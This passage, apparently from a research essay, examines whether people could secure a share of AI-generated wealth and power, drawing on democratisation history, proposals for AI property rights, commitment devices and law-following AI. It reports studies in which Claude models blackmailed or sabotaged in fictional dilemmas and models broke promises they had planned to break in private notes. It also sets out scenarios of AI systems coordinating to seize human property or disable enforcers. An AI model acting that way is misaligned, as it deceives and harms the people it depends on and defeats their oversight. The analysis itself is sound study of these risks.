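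If they are right, powerful people might share decisions even with people who can't threaten them. Epidemics spread across London, so the rich had a reason to pay for drains in poor districts. Controllers of AI might likewise want a broad electorate to stop politicians from favouring a rival company, or to make governments deal with engineered diseases and faulty AI systems that endanger everyone. But they would have much less reason to want this if they could protect themselves separately. Public goods such as sewers and safe AI systems also don't provide people with an income.

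Both theories assume that elites chose reform deliberately. The political scientist Daniel Treisman doubts that they usually did. His *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) covers every case of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. He finds that some rulers, such as Frederick VII of Denmark in 1848, did choose reform deliberately, but most cases look less clearly deliberate. If rulers often lose control by accident, people can't count on getting the vote merely because offering it would, in theory, serve the elite's interest.

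### Can the vote outlast the power that won it?

In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite can't take back the vote. They argue that excluding people becomes harder once political parties have formed. But their own historical account includes a counterexample. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the next year.

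Even a small risk of losing the vote can make a revolt worth more to the poor. Suppose that in any year the elite might cancel the vote for good, after which the poor get nothing. In the example, the vote is worth less than a revolt if the yearly chance of cancellation is greater than one in fifteen.

Elites can also keep their influence over policy without taking the vote away. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish the power people have by law from the power they get through money, organisation or force. An elite that loses legal power has a reason to spend more on lobbying, bribery or private violence. Its members can organise more easily than millions of voters because they are few and each has a lot at stake. In some versions of the model, their extra spending completely cancels out the effect of the vote. The result is what Acemoglu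 and Robinson call "captured democracy", in which elections continue but policy favours the elite as often as it did before.

In the invented example, an elite could use its influence to cut the voters' benefit from 8 a year to 5 without provoking a revolt, because 5 a year is worth 50. Once revolt became impossible, the elite could cut the benefit to nothing. The model shows that such cuts can happen, but they don't always, since taxes and welfare grew in twentieth-century democracies. Workers in those democracies could still strike, however, so we can't tell from their experience what the vote alone would have achieved.

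The American South shows what can happen when voters lose outside support. After the Civil War, Black men voted in large numbers and won public office, protected by federal troops. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. After 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect Southern elections. White Democrats had already used violence and fraud to keep Black people from voting, and from about 1890 Southern states added poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that did not mention race. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900.

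The courts didn't help. Jackson Giles, a Black citizen of Alabama, sued because officials had refused to register him to vote. The US Supreme Court rejected his case in 1903, the same year it told Lone Wolf to appeal to Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a court order would achieve little if the state's white population intended to keep Black people from voting, and that relief would have to come from the state or the political branches of the federal government.

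The economist Suresh Naidu measured the effects of disenfranchisement in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012) by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. Poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced turnout by 8% to 22%. The number of teachers per child fell by 10% to 23% in Black schools but did not change significantly in white schools. Naidu estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained about 12%.

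Southern landowners depended heavily on Black labour throughout this period. This gave them a reason to take the vote away, because workers with less schooling had fewer alternatives to farm work. It also limited how badly landowners could treat people, since workers could leave. Naidu found that the Black population fell by about 4% in the affected counties. Controllers who needed no workers would gain less from keeping people uneducated, but they would also lose nothing if people left.

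Congress restored effective voting rights to Black Southerners with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, after decades of lawsuits, boycotts and marches. Millions of Black Southerners had by then moved to northern and western states, where they could vote and pressure national politicians. Black Southerners recovered their rights partly because they still had this leverage outside the South. If AI made people dispensable everywhere at once, they would have nowhere comparable to go.

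### If the state needs neither workers nor soldiers

The vote has rarely been people's only protection. Germany became a full democracy in 1918 and 1919, after its armies collapsed and the authorities feared revolution. Sweden, which had stayed out of the war, completed its reforms in 1918 amid mass protests by workers. Dower and colleagues mention another theory, by Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, that rulers share power to make people more willing to fight in wars. In each case, anyone who ignored an election could expect resistance from workers or soldiers.

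Automation could remove both dangers, and revolts may become harder to organise even before then. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) argues that people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards and gradually get used to the loss. Ova estimates that the opportunity to revolt lasts between four and nine years, but this is only a rough guide because it is based on how quickly happiness recovers after a setback, not on a count of revolutions. Ova also models the effect of personalised news feeds, whose readers may each assume that they are alone in their anger because they can't see how many others share it, as a crowd in a public square can.

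If Ova is right, people have less time to win a guarantee than they might expect from the slow spread of AI. A sudden wave of job losses could give them a few years of influence. If they accepted cash during those years and later adapted to a lower income, they might never be able to ask for anything more.

### Income or decision rights?

An income without decision rights resembles the payment an elite makes in a year when it is threatened. An elite prefers such payments to sharing power if they are enough to keep people quiet. A generous early offer from the controllers of AI could therefore reflect goodwill or an attempt to avoid giving up control. People have good reason to use their leverage to secure decision rights first, because the power to tax AI companies would let them vote themselves an income later, while an income alone may not let them gain control.

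Citizens of democracies can already vote to tax AI companies, but the governments they elect may come to rely on AI that someone else controls to carry out the decision. The most valuable rights would therefore concern who commands the AI used by the army, the police, the tax office and the election authorities. Dividing that command among several bodies, each answerable to voters, would make it harder for one group to take control.

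The default when nobody acts also matters. Southern states made people pay a tax or satisfy an official before they could vote, so officials could exclude people by doing nothing. A right over AI would be safer if inaction favoured the public. For example, operating licences could lapse each year unless an elected assembly renewed them. If a licence lapsed, the controllers would have to defy the law openly to keep their systems running, which would give people a clear moment to resist. But people would still need some means of switching the systems off.

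Partial rights give people some power, but less than they appear to. Peasants held a majority in only eight of the 365 Russian assemblies. But Dower and colleagues cite earlier research showing that spending on public services rose more where peasants had more seats, probably because they could form majorities with sympathetic nobles. A minority of the voting shares in an AI company could help in the same way if the other shareholders disagreed among themselves.

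Political rights also usually stop at the border. British reforms gave most working men at home the vote by 1884, but most people in the colonies, whose labour and taxes also supported the empire, could not vote for the Parliament that ruled them. Most people in 2046 could be in a similar position if nearly all the powerful AI companies are in a few countries. Even with a secure vote at home, they might have no power to tax or stop a company abroad.

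## Would AI systems have their own reasons to respect human property?

The elites who shared power in those cases and those who took it back were human. AI systems that pursued their own goals might feel no obligation to anyone, and they might eventually not need human work. Several writers argue that such systems would still respect human property out of self-interest.

### Shared law instead of shared values

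In an early version of the argument, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another to retire in. They would look for low prices and laws that protected them from thieves, rather than study surveys of the inhabitants' moral opinions. Hanson thinks people should judge a future full of far more capable robots in the same way. People might have no skills left to sell, but if the robots respected property, human savings would buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

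Hanson adds the condition that the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. Citizens who rely on their country's courts have a reason to keep those courts honest, which also benefits foreigners who live there. A separate court for foreigners could become corrupt without harming citizens.

The comparison to a retired foreigner is a little too comforting, because she can usually move again, and her own government can protest if someone robs her. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, adds that an AI that wanted people to do well would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. Hanson's argument matters most if nobody can count on building such an AI.

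### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi explains why AI systems might want to keep a law that protects human property. Assadi's example is Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution and take all of that property, and Alaskans could not stop them by force. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would likewise worry about being next if humans were robbed, even if those humans did no work and lived on their investments.

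In a hypothetical example, humans own a tenth of all wealth, and AI systems could seize it at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Each system would become a ninth richer. With the usual discount factor of 0.9, the seizure would still be a mistake for a system that had previously felt safe if it then saw a yearly risk of more than about one in 80 of losing everything it owned. If humans owned only a hundredth, a risk of about one in 890 would be enough to deter it. A smaller human share would therefore take less risk to protect, but a system that saw no risk to itself would seize even a tiny share.

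Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain without compensation. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. A civil war caused some of that collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were producing things, so their failure is weak evidence about what happens when the people robbed produce nothing.

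Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that AI systems could agree to take property only from owners who did nothing useful, which would leave productive systems with nothing to fear. Assadi replied that newer systems will eventually replace today's productive ones, and the replaced systems will then want to live on their savings. This is a good answer if AI keeps improving and old systems survive and keep their own property. It fails if developers can keep upgrading the same systems, though Assadi suggests that people might then be upgradable too.

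The strongest systems might never expect to become obsolete, but Assadi thinks they could still hold back from seizing human property, because weaker systems might then refuse to work for the same wages. Filan answered that the strongest systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi suggested in reply that the weaker systems could threaten to wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models may always suit simple, repetitive jobs. In this case, people's safety depends on whether the strongest systems still need the weaker ones.

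### Making trade worth more than attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the danger of a fight between humans and AI. Under present law, a company may delete or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes. A capable AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and humans who expect this have a reason to attack before it does. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but when both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had.

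Promising not to attack would be pointless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce the promise. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that humans and AI systems could make small trades. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and attacking could win a side 5,000, each side would gain more from 1,667 trades than from attacking.

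The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but that is true only if the trades are large or frequent enough. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, trade that starts now and continues for ever is worth ten times its yearly value, so it would have to bring each side at least 500 a year to match the prize of 5,000 for a successful attack. That prize might also grow with the AI economy.

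Even then, war remains a stable outcome alongside peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If trade is worth 6,000 in total, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more likely to trade than to fight.

There is evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But in these cases both sides had something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan would fail if human work lost all its value to AI.

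They think that could take a very long time, partly because of comparative advantage, the idea behind Noah Smith's hopes for human jobs. They add that it depends on what AI runs short of. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. But they share Smith's worry that an AI short of energy might deprive people of theirs. Like Goldstein's paper on war, theirs sets aside any AI that could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it.

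They also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would protect AI systems. Such a right would burden humans without benefiting them, so the systems would expect humans to withdraw it. If AI became the stronger side, people with nothing left to sell would have the same reason to expect AI systems to withdraw a dividend paid to them.

The three arguments rest on different assumptions about AI:

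| Argument | How many AI systems? | How different are they? | How well do they coordinate? | Must people still be useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Many | Their values can vary widely | Badly enough to need law | No |
| Assadi | Many, none able to win alone | Several levels of ability, with newer systems overtaking older ones | Better than humans, but imperfectly | No |
| Salib and Goldstein | One is enough | They can be identical | Perfectly, if they like | Yes |

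Each argument covers some cases that the others miss. A single AI that needed people might trade with them, and many AI systems that didn't need people might still keep property law because it benefited them. But none of the arguments gives a single AI, or a group acting as one, a reason to respect human property if it doesn't need people.

### A line around humans

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* identifies a weakness in how law restrains the strong. Law lasts because a large majority is ready to side with the victim of any attack. Someone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit most of that majority in secret, and anyone they approach might report them. But if there is an obvious line between humans and AI systems, and every AI system expects the others to side against humans, nobody has to recruit anyone. After humans lose their property, the AI systems that still own property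 may feel as safe as before, because no other dividing line is as clear.

This objection has considerable historical support. After Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews, Italian bankers went on lending to English kings. Assadi argues that the United States harmed itself in the 1830s by driving the Cherokees off land it had promised them, because other Native American nations then had less reason to trust it. That is probably right, but the fear spread among Native Americans, while white Americans went on buying and improving land.

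The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. According to a historian quoted by Salib and Goldstein, foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. Robbing one group can therefore hurt others who do business with it, but the damage to trade did not make the Inquisition stop.

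Assadi replies that most of the natural ways to divide the world don't lead to war, and asks why a conflict would set AI systems against humans when mixed alliances are possible. Assadi also thinks that denying AI systems any rights would itself create that division, as slavery did. In Haiti, for instance, after the slaves had won their freedom, their leader ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

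As a present-day test, Filan argued that people who expect AI to surpass them have a reason to set a good example by treating weaker creatures well. Yet Filan believed that even among people who work on AI risk, most still eat meat. Assadi answered that most people have never considered the idea and that animals don't respect anyone's rights. Both points are fair, but people who work on AI risk have considered the idea, and the prospect of being surpassed has apparently not changed what most of them eat.

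### Losing property without a theft

AI systems could also keep property law and use it to strip people of what they own. Suppose a woman's land earns her 10 a year as a farm but would earn 50 as a data center. An AI-controlled legislature then sets the yearly land tax at 45. She can't pay, so she has to sell, and the price will be low because the buyer keeps only 5 a year after tax. AI landowners pay the tax too, but they get the money back if the government spends it on power lines that only they use.

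Procedural rules could work the same way. A registry might cancel any title whose owner failed to answer a query within a second. The rule wouldn't mention humans, just as the poll taxes and literacy tests of the American South didn't mention race.

Assadi's reasoning is a partial reply. Such rules would also hurt old, slow AI systems, so those systems might resist them. People would then have allies, but only against rules that hurt both groups. A tax on food or housing, for example, would not hurt an outdated AI.

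In an interview with AXRP, Assadi doesn't expect people to keep everything they own. Assadi thinks AI systems will eventually control most property whatever people do, and that after some conflict people might "get less than we were supposed to get". Assadi guesses that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5% to 10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Even if those guesses are right, people could avoid such a disaster and still lose nine tenths of their share.

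### Systems that can trust each other without law

Property rules are useful to parties that can't fully trust one another. Filan suggested that AI systems might make an advance in coordination as great as human language, for example by running accurate simulations of each other. If each could check what the others would do, they could agree to take human property without going on to take one another's.

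Assadi doubts that AI systems could ever be so sure of one another, because they could still hide information and face commitment problems, as rational states do in Fearon's account. Neural networks are hard to understand by inspecting their internals, so a system might prove little by showing a rival its code. Two systems could jointly build a third to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a flaw in the new system.

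Assadi also points out that better coordination doesn't always lead to robbery. Amazon is much better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't rob him. But both are subject to a state stronger than either of them, and AI systems that had taken over the state would not be.

Relying on the number of AI systems would be dangerous, because many may be copies. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals could behave as a single decision-maker. Assadi accepts that property rights would do little to restrain one AI, or one well-coordinated group, that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy. Assadi estimates a 5% to 10% chance of a runaway acceleration in AI software, but calls the data behind this personal estimate extremely noisy.

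### What happened in Tasmania

Assadi considers the British colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century the most plausible case where taking everything from a weaker people made economic sense. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had few tools. Settlers killed many of the inhabitants, and the colonial government removed most of the others. Assadi thinks the situation with AI will be different, because in Tasmania the technological gap was enormous from the start and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan objected that the gap between AI and people would presumably grow as large one day. Assadi answered that by then AI and people would have lived under the same property law for a very long time.

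The history gives this answer less support than it seems to. British officials regarded Aboriginal Tasmanians as subjects whom the law protected, but that law did not recognise their ownership of the land. Assadi also says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In fact, George Augustus Robinson, who worked for the colonial government, persuaded most of the survivors in the early 1830s to stop fighting and move to Flinders Island, where many of them died. In 1846 a group of those still alive petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had made an agreement with the governor and had kept their part of it. (Assadi describes the Tasmanians as having died out, but Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today.)

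Sharing a legal system protects people only if the law recognises what they own. The Tasmanians' agreement did little to protect them once they had surrendered their means of fighting.

### Making human claims hard to single out

If the fear of losing their own property next would restrain AI systems, people should make human claims as hard as possible to separate from AI claims. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, use the same institutions to keep the peace, and have as few formal legal differences as possible. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* also warns against separate laws for the two groups, and expresses hope for a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations that would blur the line between them.

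For the citizen of 2046, this would mean owning the same ordinary shares as AI systems. Foreign lenders are similarly safer when they hold the same bonds as a government's own citizens. The same registry would record her shares and theirs, and the same courts would hear their disputes, so a ruling against her would set a precedent against them. This would give her yearly payment from the government almost no protection, because no AI system would depend on a payment like it.

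Special citizen shares that nobody may sell would weaken AI systems' reasons to respect human property, because such shares would show exactly which holdings belong to humans. People could instead avoid selling too cheaply by putting ordinary shares into a trust that pays out only income. These trusts would not single out human property, provided that AI systems used them too.

The argument is also a reason to let AI systems keep their property after newer ones replace them. Every working system would then have a reason to defend the property of owners who no longer work. Governments would want several independent developers, because if the world ran on copies of one model, there might be only one owner who mattered.

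All this requires AI systems to own property, which would let them accumulate wealth and probably political influence, and the human share would shrink faster. Filan also asked why any company would pay to build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi suggested training AI systems to hand over much of their pay, or giving the developer a fixed part of each system's earnings.

Shared courts would also need judges and officials who could keep up with AI litigants. These would probably be AI systems, so Mohseni's warning about depending on the goodwill of AI enforcers would apply here as well.

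## Could AI systems be built to keep agreements made with humans?

People can, at least in principle, examine an AI system for signs that it would break an agreement, and they can redesign it. The Kiowa could do neither with the US Congress before it broke their treaty. If engineers could build AI systems that kept agreements even when breaking them would benefit the systems, technology might provide the enforcement that earlier bargains lacked.

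### Why a promise has to be visible

In the case known as Parfit's hitchhiker, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines being stranded in a desert. A stranger could drive him home for a reward, but Parfit can't pay until they arrive, and he can't lie convincingly. If he always does what is best for himself, he will have no reason to pay once he is safe. The stranger can see this and drives away. If Parfit were someone who would keep his word, he would get home and be better off even after paying.

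AI systems, or the companies that control them, are in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker while they still need people's work, electricity and permission, because they can offer a share of the wealth only later. In Parfit's story, the driver can read the hitchhiker's character, and the hitchhiker can't change it on the way home. People who bargain with AI would need to tell whether it will keep its word, and to know that it can't change before it has to pay.

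The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized a related idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each side hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other side's program before acting. In Salib and Goldstein's model, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and war 1,000, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing. If both sides submit the same program, one that attacks unless the other program is identical to it, neither attacks. A side that submitted anything else would be attacked and get at most 1,000, so peace is stable even if the two sides meet only once.

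Requiring the programs to be identical is fragile, since one extra space would prevent cooperation. Mihály Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs can also cooperate if each can prove that the other will. But neither side may swap its program after the other has read it, and a modern AI model is much harder to read than a few lines of code. It consists of billions of numbers, so engineers mostly judge it by what it does and by the reasoning it writes down. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that written reasoning may become a poorer guide, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

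People might need to be very sure that an AI would keep an agreement before they accepted it. In the earlier example of a yearly pie, humans could get 4.8 by fighting at once, or 5 from an equal split that the AI kept for ever. If the AI broke the agreement after a year and dictated terms, they would get only 1.22. They should accept the split only if they are at least about 95% sure that it will last. If the AI offered them three fifths of the pie, being 74% sure would be enough. So a party whose promises are hard to check can partly make up for it by offering better terms.

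### Who could tamper with it?

Engineers might train an AI to keep promises in general, put an AI in charge of one agreement, or help both parties build an enforcer that neither controls.

| Design | Who could inspect it | Who could alter it | Who could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI trained to keep promises or obey the law | Its developer, while outsiders can mostly only test it | Its developer, by retraining it | Whoever uses it, by switching to another model |
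| An AI that carries out one agreement, such as paying the citizen her yearly share | Both parties, if the agreement says so | Whoever runs its computers | The court or legislature that appointed it |
| An enforcer that the parties build together | Both parties' engineers, during construction | Neither party alone, if the design works | Both parties together, or anyone who can overpower it |

### An AI that refuses illegal orders

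O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the most developed proposal for training AI systems to keep a commitment in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

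O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so developers could train agents to follow a broad range of existing laws, whereas earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties on the agents themselves. Suing the owner afterwards is a weak safeguard when the owner is the state, because governments and their officials are often immune from lawsuits. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes such an AI as able to bear legal duties without having the full rights of a legal person, so the approach would not require anyone to give AI systems property. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving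 them any official power.

Automation could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a ruler's orders, but a law-following AI would refuse illegal orders. In 2046, for example, a law-following payments system would refuse a minister's order to skip citizens' yearly payment if the law still required it.

But a law-following AI would stop paying if the legislature repealed the law. The Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to break the Kiowa's treaty, and Alaska's court upheld the cut to the dividend, so such an AI would have carried out both actions. The design protects people better against coups and officials who ignore the law than against lawful majorities. It would make a constitutional guarantee stronger, because a government could not break the guarantee just by giving its staff orders. It would have to amend the constitution or persuade a court.

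### Do trained commitments hold in new situations?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas cut the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

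A larger set of these examples brought it down to about 1%. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well with 1/28 as much text, and the improvement carried over better to a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of it was aimed at the blackmail test.

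Training can change behaviour in situations it did not cover, but a good test score doesn't show that it has. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the models that followed. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good conduct depended on playing the character of Claude, which it could stop doing. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

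In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested promise-keeping directly by putting nine AI models into six simple games. In one game, diners who have agreed to split the bill each choose a cheap or an expensive dish. The researchers told each model what it had publicly announced and asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% to 68.2% across models. They broke their word in 73% of the cases where they could gain without hurting the group, but in 38% of those where they could gain at its expense. Most models' explanations usually didn't mention that they were breaking a promise.

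These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The models had not chosen the promises, which were not binding, and they had been instructed to maximise their own payout. A person given the same instructions might bluff too.

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models made their own announcements and played ten rounds in groups of five. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the reward depends on whichever member makes the least effort, but broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where somebody has to volunteer and take a smaller reward. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%. In the games where models broke their word most often, they had usually planned to do so in their private notes before making the announcement.

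Some broken announcements did no harm. One model repeatedly announced that it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole table better off. Models also sometimes broke fewer announcements when the game was repeated. In the bill-splitting game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, though the rate later rose to between 12% and 28%.

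Companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. But if a model can be perfectly honest in one game and unreliable in the next, its behaviour while it depends on people is weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer did. Researchers can test this in advance only with fictional scenarios, which the model might recognise as fiction.

An honest system can also promise something it can't deliver. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that are defective from the start because an agent's operator has given it no means of keeping them. A model that sincerely promised the citizen a payment in 2046 would be making this kind of promise, because it doesn't own the money and its developer will have replaced it long before then.

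### Machines that enforce one agreement

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers how agreements could be kept without relying on an AI's general good character. The paper is mainly about rival powers such as the United States and China, which Forethought thinks might gain by agreeing to share future resources before either pulls ahead.

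Each side could bind itself by handing some decisions to an AI system that would punish its own owner for a breach. This would work like the deposit described earlier, but would not need a custodian. If the system would destroy equipment worth 15 to the controllers, they would again lose 33 by seizing shares worth 30. But if they had more than a one-in-five chance of disabling the system first, their expected loss would fall below 30 and they would seize the shares.

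Forethought also suggests that each side could let an AI system retaliate against the other's breaches. People often don't carry out a threat that has failed to deter, because retaliating then only adds to the damage. A machine could be built to retaliate anyway. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to ensure a nuclear response even if an attack killed the country's leaders, was a crude example. An AI system could respond to a small breach with a small penalty.

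The main difficulty is verification. One side may know that its own system works as agreed, but the other side has to confirm it, and the first side could show inspectors one system while another is in charge. Forethought thinks technologies for breaking away from a deal might also be easy to build in secret. The mechanisms for keeping agreements would be new and barely tested when leaders had to rely on them, and leaders might find them too strange to trust.

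A jointly built enforcer would avoid some of this. In Forethought's example, the United States and China create an impartial military under AI systems bound to uphold their agreement. Human institutions of this kind have never been feasible, because an enforcer strong enough to be useful is also worth capturing. Forethought hopes both sides could design the AI's motives together and make them tamper-proof and easy to check. It is fairly unsure whether such a deal would be possible, but more hopeful than not.

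An enforcer would also need upgrades, because one that never changed would soon be weaker than the newest AI systems it was supposed to restrain. Whoever supplied the upgrades could slip in new instructions, so both parties would have to approve each upgrade. Either party could then block upgrades until the enforcer was too weak to enforce the agreement.

Ordinary people would find all this harder than a great power would. China could send its own engineers to inspect an American system and could withdraw from a deal it didn't trust. An ordinary citizen would have to rely on experts working for her government, which might itself owe her the money. Citizens would therefore need their own inspectors with a legal right of access, and would have to win that right while those controlling the AI systems still needed their consent.

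### Promises made to AI systems

Humans could also make promises to AI systems while humans are still stronger. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes offering large rewards to AI systems that have goals of their own but cooperate with people anyway. Humans would deliver these rewards once they had solved alignment and could check which systems had helped. A system that admitted to having harmful goals would get something sooner, such as computing time in a secure environment.

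The essay reduces the system's choice to an inequality. It should cooperate if:

p × C > d × (T − C)

C is what the reward is worth to the system, and T is what an AI takeover would be worth to it. The variable p is the chance that humans stay in control even if the system turns against them, and d is how much its defection would raise the chance of a takeover. With invented values of 10 for C, 100 for T, 0.7 for p and 0.05 for d, the left side is 7 and the right side is 4.5, so the system cooperates. If it thinks humans are only 50% likely to deliver the reward, C falls to 5. The left side is then 3.5 and the right side is 4.75, so it defects.

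Humans would face the same temptation that worries the citizen, because they could keep the money once they were safe. The essay answers that payment would by then be very cheap, many of those who promised would still be alive, and keeping the promise would be right. It recommends written commitments, a dedicated fund, and prompt payment of the smaller rewards, so that later systems would have evidence that humans keep their word.

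A record of kept promises would be useful, but developers are undermining it by routinely testing models with invented scenarios, as Kutasov and colleagues did. A model that receives a generous offer therefore has good reason to suspect another test. Developers could reserve a channel or phrase that they never use deceptively, though they would have to avoid using it even in tests that seemed important.

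The essay expects rewards to work best on systems of roughly human ability that can't take over by themselves. More capable systems might find it easier to make a deal with one another. Even a system that trusted humans completely would not have promised them anything. If it later became the stronger party, people could point to their good record, but the system would still need a reason to reciprocate.

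### Extortion and bad terms

Devices that make promises believable also make threats believable. Suppose the controllers of AI threatened to wreck the power grid unless people accepted 2% of AI wealth. People might refuse, doubting that the controllers would destroy a grid they also need. But if a machine that nobody could stop would carry out the threat, people would probably do better to give in. If both sides built such machines and each demanded 60%, the machines would ruin everyone. The side that commits first has the advantage, and that is likely to be the side with the better engineers.

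Tennenholtz's mathematics allows unfair bargains as well as fair ones. Programs that read each other can sustain any outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 1,000 in the example above. For example, humans might submit a program that never attacks as long as the AI submits one that attacks 60% of the time. Humans would then average 1,200 and the AI 4,200. Humans who submitted anything else would get at most 1,000, so this unfair bargain is as stable as the fair one.

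An AI that reliably obeys the law can also help enforce bad laws. An AI registrar that deferred to the courts would have refused to register Jackson Giles to vote in Alabama, as the human officials did, and would never have made an exception out of sympathy or carelessness.

Forethought suggests several safeguards against bad terms. The law could cap the share of future wealth that people may commit, perhaps at 10%. The parties could also agree to let a future AI model cancel the deal if it finds that they misjudged the terms, given what they could have known when they signed. This clause would help a citizen who had sold her claim for a few months' rent, but it would also give the controllers a way out. They could argue that they had misjudged how much they were promising, and they might own the model that decides. It would be safer to let only the weaker party, or independent trustees acting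 for it, ask for cancellation.

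## Should entitlements be fixed now or later?

People who settle their share of AI wealth in 2027 can still strike, vote and withhold taxes to get good terms, but they will know very little about the wealth they are dividing. If they wait until 2040, they will know far more but may have far less bargaining power.

### Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win

Forethought argues that some agreements about AI can be made only before the outcome is known, just as a homeowner can insure her house against lightning only before it strikes. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. One of them will eventually use AI to gain control of 10,000 units, while the other will keep only 1. Both agree that each country has an even chance of being the one that gains.

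Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every tenfold increase adds the same amount of utility. Going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If utility is counted in powers of ten, 10,000 units score 4 and 1 unit scores 0, so the gamble averages 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each country should therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000.

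If the United States wins with probability p, the gamble is worth 10^(4p) units to the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) to China. The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country receives that much.

| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Gain from a deal, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
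| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

The gain shrinks because a country that is almost sure to win has little reason to insure itself. An even split benefits both countries only while neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

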